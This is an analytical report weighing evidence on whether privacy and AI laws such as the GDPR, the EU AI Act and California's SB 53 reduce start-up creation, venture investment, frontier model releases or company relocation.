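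The 2025 paper also implies a smaller overall effect than the earlier paper's 26.1%. Deals completed by European investors fell by 13%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. Europeans led about three quarters of European deals, so the weighted average of the falls for American and European investors is roughly 15%. The two papers used different samples, and the 2025 paper covers eight more months, when investment may have been recovering. NBER's summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), reports that the American retreat eased over time and puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year.

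### Fewer apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported larger effects, but their evidence was weaker. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%, with a margin of error from roughly 30% to 60%.

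Users hardly noticed the apps that disappeared, which had accounted for about 3.3% of all use. The apps that nobody launched may have mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that eventually reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. That estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps, that the fall would last, and that the missing apps were a random selection. The economists acknowledged that it also leaves out the value of better privacy.

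The main difficulty in studying the GDPR's effect on apps was finding apps that the law had not affected. Of the apps made in the EU, 42.1% disappeared in the year after the law took effect. For apps made in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The GDPR applies to any developer with users in the EU, so it may have driven out apps everywhere, but a change at Google could also explain the losses.

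Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the time, and its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. So many separate developers are unlikely to have withdrawn their apps on the same day. Apple's store had no similar drop. The Oxford researchers had no record of Google's removals either, and said that without one it would be nearly impossible to separate the effect of the removals from that of the GDPR.

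Janßen and colleagues had already addressed part of this. They judged that the changes to Google's privacy policies came too early or too late to explain the losses. They also found that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive information disappeared within a quarter of the GDPR taking effect, compared with 15.6% of apps that asked for none. We would expect that difference if the law was responsible. But 15.6% is still three or four times the usual rate, so something else, perhaps paperwork or Google, also drove out apps with little personal data to protect.

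The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because it was about as large in Apple's store. It began in both stores before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because the market was filling up. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. Europe clearly lost some apps because of the GDPR, but it is doubtful that the law removed a third of those in the store. The study is still a working paper, and it gives the rise in use per new app as 49%, 63% and "about a quarter" in different places.

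### The French 50-employee threshold

A law can also discourage innovation among companies it does not yet cover. French labour law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examined what companies did as they approached that size. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), which mistakenly described the labour rules as a higher tax.

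Aghion and colleagues found that the share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold. Those companies also responded less to rising demand for their products. A company with 48 employees and a promising idea might have to hire people to exploit it, and would then come under all the extra rules at once. In the working-paper version, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5.4%. They observed the dip near the threshold directly, but the national figure comes from a model fitted to the data.

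The loss was confined to incremental improvements to existing technology. The Cato Institute's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a brief on the study, explains that a company willing to cross the 50-employee threshold would aim for a breakthrough big enough to take it well past that size.

### PerceptIn's compliance bill

Opponents of AI regulation also cite PerceptIn, a start-up whose compliance costs far exceeded its budget. A Fortune commentary, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), used the case to argue against state AI laws and credited it to Harvard Kennedy School researchers. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, gives a nearly identical account. The original, *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), is by Wu and Liu,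 PerceptIn's own chief operating officer and chief executive.

PerceptIn made small self-driving vehicles. A European city invited it to run a pilot service and asked how it would reduce the risks in 40 situations. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for dealing with regulators. It spent 400 days and $200,000 because each answer led to more questions. The often-quoted figure of $344,000 is its average compliance cost per deployment, about 2.3 times what it spent on research and development for each deployment.

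These costs came from getting permission to operate driverless vehicles, not from laws like SB 53 or Colorado's. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (Wu and Liu, 2021) reports that PerceptIn received the European invitation in late 2018, which was more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. China had no official testing standard, so PerceptIn spent $25,000 a month on a test site to convince the authorities that its vehicles were safe. In Japan it spent $500,000, partly on marketing campaigns meant to win the government's confidence.

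PerceptIn's experience in the United States does support the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, since its test results from California gave it no advantage when it applied for a permit in Indiana. But Wu and Liu wanted a single standard and an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which would mean far more regulation than SB 53. The company's experience, which rests on its own account, is a good argument against open-ended approval processes, but SB 53 has no approval process.

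### The case that rules do little harm

Supporters of regulation often reply with the Porter hypothesis. The Harvard economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly or even more than fully offset the cost of compliance. A factory that has to cut its waste might discover a cheaper way to make its product. This only works if the factory had overlooked a profitable improvement, which certainly happens, but a legislator can't count on it.

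*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) applies the argument to AI. It cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead to innovation in cleaner technology. Such innovation may not increase innovation overall, because the same engineers might otherwise have invented something else. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that an industry's compliance costs had little relationship to the number of patents it applied for. Jia and colleagues cite that result against Porter, but it is equally evidence against the view that compliance costs reduce invention.

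Abiri also claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Standards probably helped electric cars, but so did subsidies and cheaper batteries, and Abiri would need to show what the two companies would have done without the standards. The venture capital results after the GDPR are evidence against the second claim.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to causes other than its digital laws. These causes include a market still divided along national lines, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and difficulty attracting talent from abroad.

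The figures on venture capital fit this explanation. Over the past decade, European venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP, compared with 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. They count 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion and 11 in the EU. Even if the GDPR had cut European venture investment by 26% for the whole decade, including the years before it existed, investment without the law would have been about 0.27% of GDP, well under half the American level.

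So the GDPR could have done real damage while explaining only a small part of the gap. Bradford's argument undermines the claim that Europe is behind because it regulates, but it can't show that a particular rule was harmless. Not everyone agrees that regulation is a minor cause. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness named regulatory burdens on young technology companies as a key driver of the gap, along with weak venture funding.

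Supporters of regulation also point to the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies test new products on real customers under supervision. Participants reportedly raised 6.6 times more investment than their peers. But the regulator chose the participants, and a promising product and competent managers would appeal to investors too. A better test would compare the companies it accepted with those it narrowly rejected, or track participants' funding before and after they entered. Even if the sandbox caused the whole difference, that would mainly show the value of help with existing financial rules, and would be weak evidence about the effect of adding new ones.

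### Applying the GDPR results to SB 53

Evidence from the GDPR applies to another law only if that law would affect companies in a similar way. This depends on which companies the law covers, whether the costs it imposes are fixed or grow with company size, whether it restricts something companies need to make their products, and whether it exempts small firms.

SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, while the GDPR applies to any business that handles the personal data of people in the EU. An investor considering a two-person app company in 2018 therefore had to think about the GDPR. The same investor can ignore SB 53 today, because such a company will not train a frontier model.

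SB 53 could still affect start-ups through their suppliers. Jia and colleagues note that many start-ups in 2018 depended on how platforms such as Google and Facebook chose to comply with the GDPR, and the platforms often announced their plans only around the deadline. Start-ups that build on a frontier model similarly depend on its developer. But SB 53 mostly requires the developer to publish documents and report incidents, so the developer has little reason to change its terms for customers.

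The GDPR and SB 53 are more alike in their fixed costs. Under the GDPR, small companies had to pay for legal advice and data protection officers. Wu and Liu illustrate how such costs weigh more on small companies with a simulation in which fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000 a year. A company with $2 million in revenue goes from a 13% operating margin to a 7% loss, while the margin of a company ten times its size falls only from 22% to 20%. SB 53's costs are also largely fixed, but they fall mainly on companies with revenue above $500 million. A compliance team costing $8 million a year would take at most 1.6% of such a company's revenue.

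The most important difference between the GDPR and SB 53 is probably that the GDPR restricts inputs. A company can hire people to write reports, but it can't buy a replacement for data it isn't allowed to use. Many start-ups need personal data to sell advertising, and in the survey by Janßen and colleagues, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen under the GDPR. Companies have also blamed the GDPR for delays in releasing AI models in Europe. A frontier developer depends on computing power, training data and skilled researchers, and SB 53 limits none of them.

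SB 53 largely exempts small firms. The American Innovators Network warned in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* that regulating models state by state would put "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups and small businesses. A smaller developer does have some reporting duties if it trains a frontier model. A young laboratory with rich investors and few customers might fit that description, but most of the start-ups in the GDPR studies, where the youngest companies were among the hardest hit, do not.

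The French result is also relevant because exempting smaller firms creates a threshold. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue would have to spend $8 million more a year after passing that threshold. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar in sales, it recovers the cost when revenue reaches $520 million. It would have a reason to limit its growth only within that range, which a fast-growing AI company could pass in weeks. The French threshold affects far more companies, and they are small enough that a few extra duties are a much heavier burden.

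The percentages from the GDPR studies are therefore almost useless for estimating the size of SB 53's effect. As with GDPR, though, investors may react to an AI safety law within months, before courts have settled what it requires. This is a stronger argument against SB 1047 than against SB 53, because SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care in a field with few settled practices. A rule requiring a licence before training a frontier model would be even more like the laws that did damage, since it would restrict access to an essential input and could lead to the kind of open-ended questioning that PerceptIn described.

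The GDPR is a much better guide to rules on how AI is used. Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed fixed costs for assessments and notices on ordinary employers and lenders, and held them to a standard of care that no court had interpreted. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems also apply to small companies and include rules on the data used to build a system. The fall in venture deals after the GDPR took effect in 2018 is a reasonable starting point for forecasting how those duties will affect European start-ups from December 2027.

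## Measured effects of AI rules on start-ups, investment and releases

The GDPR studies show that a technology law can reduce investment, but they do not show whether AI rules have done so. Most researchers looking for direct evidence have studied the EU AI Act, the oldest of the big AI laws. Its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the studies mostly measure how people reacted to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal.

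### Start-ups, patents and medical devices after April 2021

The worst result for the Act comes from a student thesis completed in Milan in December 2025. The students took records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups for 2005 to 2023 from Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding. They used difference-in-differences to compare start-up creation in the EU and the United States before and after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. After the proposal, start-up creation in the EU fell significantly behind. The result held in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world.

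Even without the proposal, the number of new AI start-ups would probably have changed differently in the United States and Europe from 2021 to 2023. Americans started unusually many businesses of all kinds during the pandemic. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, founders rushed to build companies on the new technology. Most of the leading developers and their investors were in the United States, so it might well have pulled ahead anyway.

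The students' result for the GDPR is another reason to doubt their estimate for the AI Act. They found only a slight and temporary effect when the GDPR began to apply in 2018, even though it came with large fines, while nobody had to comply with the AI Act at any point in their data. A draft law aimed at AI might deter AI founders more than a privacy law does, but the estimate for the Act probably includes something else, such as the American boom.

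Splitting the start-ups by what they make would help test whether the Act caused the gap. If it did, European start-ups that make high-risk systems should have fallen further behind than those that make marketing tools.

Patent data support the opposite conclusion. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) compared European Patent Office applications for core AI techniques, such as neural networks, before and after the proposal. They also compared total spending on research and development (R&D).

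| Measure | Before | After | Change in the EU | Change in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI patent applications | 2016–2020 | 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% |
| The same, counting only applications that involve several countries | 2016–2020 | 2021 | +126.7% | +104.9% |
| R&D spending as a share of GDP | 2018–2020 | 2021–2023 | +4.4% | +10.5% |

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation and, combined with subsidies, encouraged it. The patent data can't support so strong a conclusion, because the "after" period is a single year. Many of that year's applications must have covered inventions that companies had finished before the Commission published its proposal in April.

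The two researchers also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of countries whose earlier AI patenting resembled Europe's. AI patenting was higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one. But when they repeated the exercise for eleven other countries, the EU ranked seventh of the twelve, so its lead could easily be chance. EU money for chips and AI research also arrived around the same time as the proposal, and they accept that they cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the proposal.

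The EU did worse than the United States on R&D spending. The paper reports that this gap has widened gradually since 2005 and did not widen faster after any of the EU laws it examined. That is a fair point, but national R&D totals cover all industries and could hide a large change in AI.

They also estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the R&D gap between the EU and the United States. That estimate uses an OECD index of general business regulation, not of AI rules, so using it to defend the AI Act would be the same mistake as using the GDPR percentages to attack SB 53.

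*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined device approvals, patent filings and venture funding in a single industry, healthcare, over six years. Its sources included the US Food and Drug Administration and the OECD. Neither approvals nor patents showed a lasting, statistically significant change after the Act was proposed in 2021. The OECD data were less clear because the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. But European start-ups raised less money than American ones long before 2021, so this difference is weak evidence that the proposal had an effect.

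The finding of no change is also weaker evidence than it seems. Medical devices take years to develop and certify, so companies had probably begun work on many of the devices approved in 2022 and 2023 before the Commission proposed the Act.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* points out that R&D spending, patents and new products each capture a different aspect of innovation, and that economic or political shifts usually accompany a new law. The EU could have lost start-ups while gaining patents if the Act's fixed costs discouraged founders but not large companies, which file many of the patents.

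Share prices offer some support for the view that the EU's AI Act favours established companies over newcomers. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the IMF, examines how investors reacted when the Commission announced its proposal for the Act. The announcement came 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT's effect on share prices does not distort the results. Shares in companies that had a large presence in the EU and were rapidly hiring AI staff did better than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies that had experience of complying with earlier rules. Investors apparently thought that the Act would make such experience, which newcomers lack, more valuable.

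This result compares companies with one another, so it does not show whether the proposal raised or lowered share prices overall. If experienced companies had lost 1% of their value and the rest 2%, the result would look the same.

The reaction to an announcement can also be larger or smaller than the effect of enforcement. The 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and the final Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list, so a founder who changed plans in 2021 was reacting to rules that later changed. *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025) reports that ten of its 11 interviewees either did not know the Act or had done nothing to comply with it, and had noticed no effect on how their companies used AI, though 11 interviews are very few.

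The postponement of the high-risk duties makes reactions even harder to interpret, because founders who doubt that a rule will ever apply as written may ignore it or wait years to see what happens. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility without giving it the capital or scale to compete.

Researchers have even less data on the effects of American state laws, because Colorado never enforced its 2024 law and SB 53 is new and covers only a handful of companies.

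### Measuring a rule in force

One of two studies that tried to measure something closer to enforcement is *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University. Ion compared business use of AI in France and the United Kingdom, which has no AI law of its own. Ion treated the EU AI Act as in force from 2024 and estimated that it lowered French adoption by 35 percentage points.

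That figure is not believable. Ion quotes official statistics showing that only 15% of British businesses used AI in September 2024, so the estimated fall is more than twice the entire British rate. Before Ion adjusted for differences in governance, innovation and digital capacity, the comparison showed French adoption rising relative to Britain's. Even the adjusted result was not significant at the usual 5% level. The adoption figures come from a file on Kaggle, a site where anyone can post data. French businesses also had no duties under the Act in 2024, as its first bans applied in February 2025. Ion advised caution about the result.

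The other study examined a real restriction, the Italian privacy regulator's block on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023 and lasted about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%.

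This is good evidence that losing access to an AI tool is expensive, or at least that investors expect it to be. It is much more relevant to bans, and to rules that would let a regulator withhold or withdraw a model, than to SB 53.

### What companies said they would do

Opponents also cite surveys, most of which ask companies what they expect to do. The best-known European one is the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. In October and November of that year, appliedAI and national AI associations questioned 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six EU countries. According to the survey's summary, 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU.

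The body of the same report gives about 12%. The figures probably differ because companies could choose more than one answer. The 113 companies gave 142 answers, so 18 answers would be 16% of the companies but just under 13% of the answers. The passage that gives 12% also reports that about 16% expected the Act to be good for their business, slightly more than the share that might stop or leave. About half expected the Act to slow their development work.

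The survey's wording may have pushed respondents towards pessimism. The questionnaire described the duties for high-risk systems and then asked how the company would respond to "those obligations", although many companies did not make high-risk systems. The option labelled "neutral impact" was negative, because it described the costs of compliance as outweighing the benefits.

Companies were also asked what compliance would cost, in a question that first gave the official estimate of €159,000 to €330,050, depending on the company. About half of the 63 that answered gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. appliedAI's slides present this as confirming the official estimate, but people who have just read a number tend to stay close to it, so the answers are not independent evidence.

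Companies also chose whether to take part, and those worried about the Act had more reason to do so. appliedAI acknowledged that it had reached only a small part of the industry and did not know how well the respondents understood the Act. About a third of them had not looked at the Act before the survey.

One start-up developing software to warn intensive-care staff of rising pressure in a patient's brain was seriously considering giving up high-risk work to concentrate on AI for the creative arts. It already faced a bill of €300,000 to €400,000 and a wait of about a year for certification under the EU's medical device rules, and the AI Act would have added to that burden. An anonymous venture capital firm, one of 15 that answered a separate questionnaire, said it had already decided to move a high-risk start-up to the United States because of the risk of such rules.

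appliedAI published the survey a month after the start-ups had answered, too soon to see what they did. Anyone with the list could now check how many of the 113 still develop AI in the EU. The result would need a benchmark, because European companies were moving abroad long before the Act. EIB's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) cites an estimate that about 10% of the EU's scale-ups (start-ups that have begun to grow quickly) move abroad, mostly to the United States. Many companies that consider moving there expect better access to markets and investment. If a tenth of the 113 had left by now, that alone would not show that the Act had driven them out.

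The US Chamber of Commerce surveyed 3,870 American businesses with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). Crenshaw and Richards report that a third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use AI at all.

The "third" may be slightly too high. According to IP Defender's *The Role of Technology in Empowering Small Businesses*, 33% of businesses that already used AI feared higher costs, 29% worried about having to reduce their use and 28% were considering scaling back. If those figures are right, Crenshaw and Richards may have rounded up or quoted the share worried about costs.

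The survey is about rules on AI use, so it provides no evidence about SB 53. It may also provide little evidence about Colorado's law, because a business that used AI only to write advertisements would have had few duties under that law. Many owners presumably answered without knowing which of their tools the law covered.

Nobody can now check whether Colorado's law would have made these businesses cut back. An Ipsos poll commissioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in May and June 2026 found that workers in small businesses were already using AI tools and that owners were seeing the effects. The debate over state laws had evidently not deterred small businesses from using AI, but the poll doesn't show what they would do if they had to carry out impact assessments.

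A survey by The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, asked about past experience, which is better evidence than intentions. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% in the United States (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). A third of the European developers said they had removed or weakened features to comply.

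The 44% is a useful benchmark because those companies faced no federal law like the AI Act. Stricter European rules, which include the GDPR, account for at most the difference of about 16 percentage points. Some of the European companies may not have been subject to the AI Act. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, apparently describing the same survey, gives a total of more than 1,000 companies and says the 60% covered developers in the EU and the UK.

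### What investors did

S&P Global (2026) found that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in EU AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than in 2024. The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal doubled from about $8.5 million to $17 million.

Two companies account for much of the growth. Mistral, the French developer of general-purpose models, raised $1.99 billion, and the German defence company Helsing raised $695 million. Even if the $6.8 billion includes both rounds in full, the remainder is about $4.1 billion, 11% more than the 2024 total. This comparison is strict, because the 2024 total still includes that year's largest deals.

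Mueller's 2021 report warned that compliance costs would cut AI investment by almost 20%. No such drop is visible, but the $6.8 billion total can't rule one out. If investors would have put $8.5 billion into EU companies without the Act, the total is a fifth lower than it would have been. The figures also exclude investors from outside the EU, so they would not show a pullback by Americans like the one that followed the GDPR.

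The fall in the number of deals is consistent with the Milan students' finding that the EU was creating fewer AI start-ups than it otherwise would have. It is equally consistent with investors putting more money into a few leading companies, which is roughly how a consultant quoted by S&P Global explained it. Comparable counts of American deals would help decide between the two explanations.

Over a longer period, Europe is far behind. The figures in the table are from the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), except the third row, which is the product of the first two.

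| Venture capital, 2020–2025 | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total invested | €252 billion | €1,330 billion |
| Share that went to AI | 18% | 34% |
| Invested in AI | About €45 billion | About €452 billion |

The American total is ten times larger. But if European investors had put 34% of their money into AI, as Americans did, the European total would still have been about €86 billion, less than a fifth of the American one. Most of the gap comes from Europe's smaller venture capital market, which an AI law can hardly explain. The Act could have affected the share that went to AI, but that share was rising and had reached 27% by the time the report came out in November 2025.

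### Frontier models since January 2026

The leading American developers did not obviously slow down after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks by 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models that month.

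The models also kept improving. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of model capabilities. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index had also risen at a steady rate. A sharp slowdown after January should have been visible in that index.

When a government stops a frontier model, the effect is obvious at once. The year's most visible interruption came from US export controls, not SB 53. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes how Anthropic cut off public access to Fable, which many considered the most capable public model, after the US government imposed the controls. They applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to suspend access for everyone to comply.

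SB 53 has not brought frontier development to a standstill. Few critics clearly predicted that a law like it would, and many were talking about the stricter SB 1047. A slight slowdown is much harder to test for, partly because developers keep spending more. Google attributed the unusually high score of one of its 2026 models to extra computing power and investment. If spending rises every year, progress can continue at its earlier rate even while a rule holds it back a little.

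There are also too few releases to detect a small delay. Suppose five developers each release a major model about every 90 days, or roughly 20 releases a year between them, and the intervals typically vary by 30 days in either direction. The margin of error on the difference between the average intervals in 2025 and 2026 would then be about 19 days. It would be obvious if SB 53 had doubled the interval to 180 days, but an extra week per release could not be detected from the release dates, even though it would put each developer about a month behind by the end of the year.

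## Did AI companies leave regulated states?

Warnings that AI companies would leave regulated states should be fairly easy to check, because a company's move is easier to see than a week's delay in releasing a model. Most of those warnings were about California, but the best-known departure was from Colorado.

### The predictions about California

Between 2 August and 6 September 2024, at least six organisations warned in writing that SB 1047 would push people, companies or money out of California. They included Andreessen Horowitz, Encina Advisors, OpenAI (2024), the venture capital association NVCA (2024), the technology trade bodies SIIA and CTA (2024), and a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024).

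| Who | Date in 2024 | What SB 1047 would do | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Probably lead developers to build "outside of California" | The duty to build in a shutdown switch |
| NVCA | 6 August | Encourage developers "to relocate to other states or nations" | The burden of compliance on small teams |
| Encina Advisors | 12 August | Make large parts of the AI industry close or leave | Uncertainty about liability |
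| OpenAI | 21 August | Lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state" | Slower growth and innovation |
| SIIA and CTA | 30 August | Lead innovators to "consider doing business elsewhere" | Liability for other people's misuse |
| California Chamber of Commerce and allies | 6 September | "drive investment to other tech hubs" in the US and abroad | Regulating the technology instead of its uses |

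None of the six said how many people or companies would leave, or by when. SIIA and CTA also wrote that if innovators stayed, American companies would struggle to keep their competitive advantage abroad, so their forecast could prove right whether or not anyone left.

OpenAI predicted that other people would move, but did not say that it would. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state.

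Some of the predictions relied on clauses that legislators removed from the bill. In August, NVCA was still objecting to a certificate about "hazardous capability" that legislators had deleted in June. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee California", but the August amendments removed that threat. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, however, was writing about the bill as passed and argued that the amendments had changed little of importance.

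Supporters of the bill predicted, with no more evidence than its opponents, that companies would stay. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode Justice wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point* that threats to leave "ring hollow" because start-ups have a better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left all these predictions untested, and SB 53 is only a partial test because it is much milder. If companies had left over SB 53, they would very likely have left over SB 1047 too. But a company that accepts having to publish a safety framework might still have left California because of a shutdown order or a fine of 30% of its computing costs.

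The industry also objected less to SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade bodies opposed it unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it.

### Money, offices and jobs in California

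According to Encina's 2024 study, AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. If SB 53 had driven many of them away, that share should have fallen after the law took effect in January 2026, or perhaps after Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The Bay Area's share of AI funding seems to have risen. *Rebound* (Randolph, 2026), a review of the regional economy, puts it at 60% for 2025. PwC's *San Francisco*, a profile of the property market, gives about 54% for San Francisco in 2026. That figure appears to cover only the city, so the share for the whole Bay Area was probably higher. The sources may define AI funding differently, and a gap of a few percentage points between them means little.

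*Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* (Fox, 2026) reports that California companies took 85% of American venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, up from 60% in 2025. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* reports that they have raised more than three times as much in 2026 as companies in the other 49 states combined. These statewide figures cover all industries, but AI accounts for most of the money.

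PwC reports that San Francisco companies raised $281.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, that 98% of the city's venture funding was for AI, and that four companies raised 86% of the total. The second row of the table excludes those four from both the city's total and the world's, on the assumption that all four are AI companies.

| AI venture funding, January to September 2026 | San Francisco | World | San Francisco's share |
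|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | $276 billion | $511 billion | 54% |
| Without the four largest recipients | $34 billion | $269 billion | 13% |

The 13% is not comparable with Encina's 52.6%, which includes the largest deals of 2023. Bay Area start-ups made only 16.6% of the world's AI deals that year, so a few large deals must already have been raising their share of the money. But the table shows that smaller companies could be gradually leaving San Francisco without much effect on the headline figure. The city's share of the number of deals in 2026 would be a better test of whether they are.

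The rest of the city's AI companies raised $34 billion in nine months, more than the entire Bay Area received in 2023. The four large companies raised about $242 billion, more than the $159 billion that NVCA counted for over 4,200 Californian AI start-ups from 2020 to August 2024.

PwC does not name the four, but most of them are probably frontier developers, since they average $60 billion. SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, so the location of the largest companies matters more for judging this law than the location of the typical start-up.

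Venture capital databases usually assign money to the location of a company's headquarters, but a developer may spend much of it on data centres in other states. Office leases are a better guide to where people work. The property company CBRE reports in *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) that technology and AI companies leased more than 14 million square feet in San Francisco and Silicon Valley in 2025. In May 2026 they were still looking for over five million more square feet in each place. PwC expects leasing in San Francisco in 2026 to beat the record of 10.4 million square feet set in 2014, although 29.3% of the city's office space is vacant.

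Companies usually sign office leases for several years, so those that signed in 2026 presumably expected to stay under SB 53. Randolph names OpenAI, xAI and Databricks among the companies with large expansions in Silicon Valley, although OpenAI had warned that engineers would leave the state.

The number of leading AI companies in California has hardly changed. Encina counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there in 2024, and Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *AI and California's Future* (2026) counted 33 in February 2026. The group had signed the coalition's request for a veto of SB 1047, so it had no obvious reason to play down departures. The coalition's letter gave a count of 35 in September 2024, but it may have used a different list of 50.

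The jobs figures are much worse than the venture capital figures. California lost 107,900 technology jobs, or 11% of the total, from August 2022 to early 2026, according to Fox. Total employment in the Bay Area was still 5.4% below its 2019 level in March 2026, according to Randolph. Investment can boom while the workforce shrinks, so citing only the venture capital figures leaves out the job losses.

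SB 53 can't have started that decline, which began more than three years before the law took effect. The August 2024 letter from a16z already noted that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. To find any effect of SB 53, researchers would have to show that California's share of American technology jobs fell faster after the law took effect, and that frontier developers were responsible for the faster decline.

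Founders may also leave California because of taxes, and the statistics don't distinguish a founder who moves to Texas to pay less tax from one who moves to avoid SB 53. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, mentions "ongoing political and tax uncertainty" in California in an otherwise positive account of the boom. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a frontier developer that moved with its researchers and named SB 53 as the reason.

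These figures rule out a mass departure of AI companies from California in 2026, but not a small loss, because the boom might have been slightly bigger without the law. They also cover at most the first nine months of the law, which is mild. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it is too early to measure any effect there.

### Can a company escape a state law by moving?

The predictions assumed that companies would gain something by leaving. That depended on whether SB 1047 applied to developers outside California, which was unsettled. Senator Scott Wiener replied to OpenAI that "locating outside of California does not avoid compliance" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024), but a16z thought developers could avoid the bill's burdens "by moving out of state".

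Each side read the law in a way that supported its forecast. If a16z was right, a developer could have moved its offices to Nevada, kept its Californian customers and dropped its safety protocol, which would have given it an incentive to leave. If Wiener was right, the developer could have avoided the law only by giving up its customers in California, which the Silicon Valley Leadership Group describes as the world's fourth-largest economy. Few companies would do that to avoid writing a safety protocol, though Lofgren thought some might.

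Moving also becomes less useful as more states adopt similar rules. A developer that left California for New York or Illinois because of SB 53 would face much the same duties there from January 2027, and in Illinois it would eventually have to pay for an audit too.

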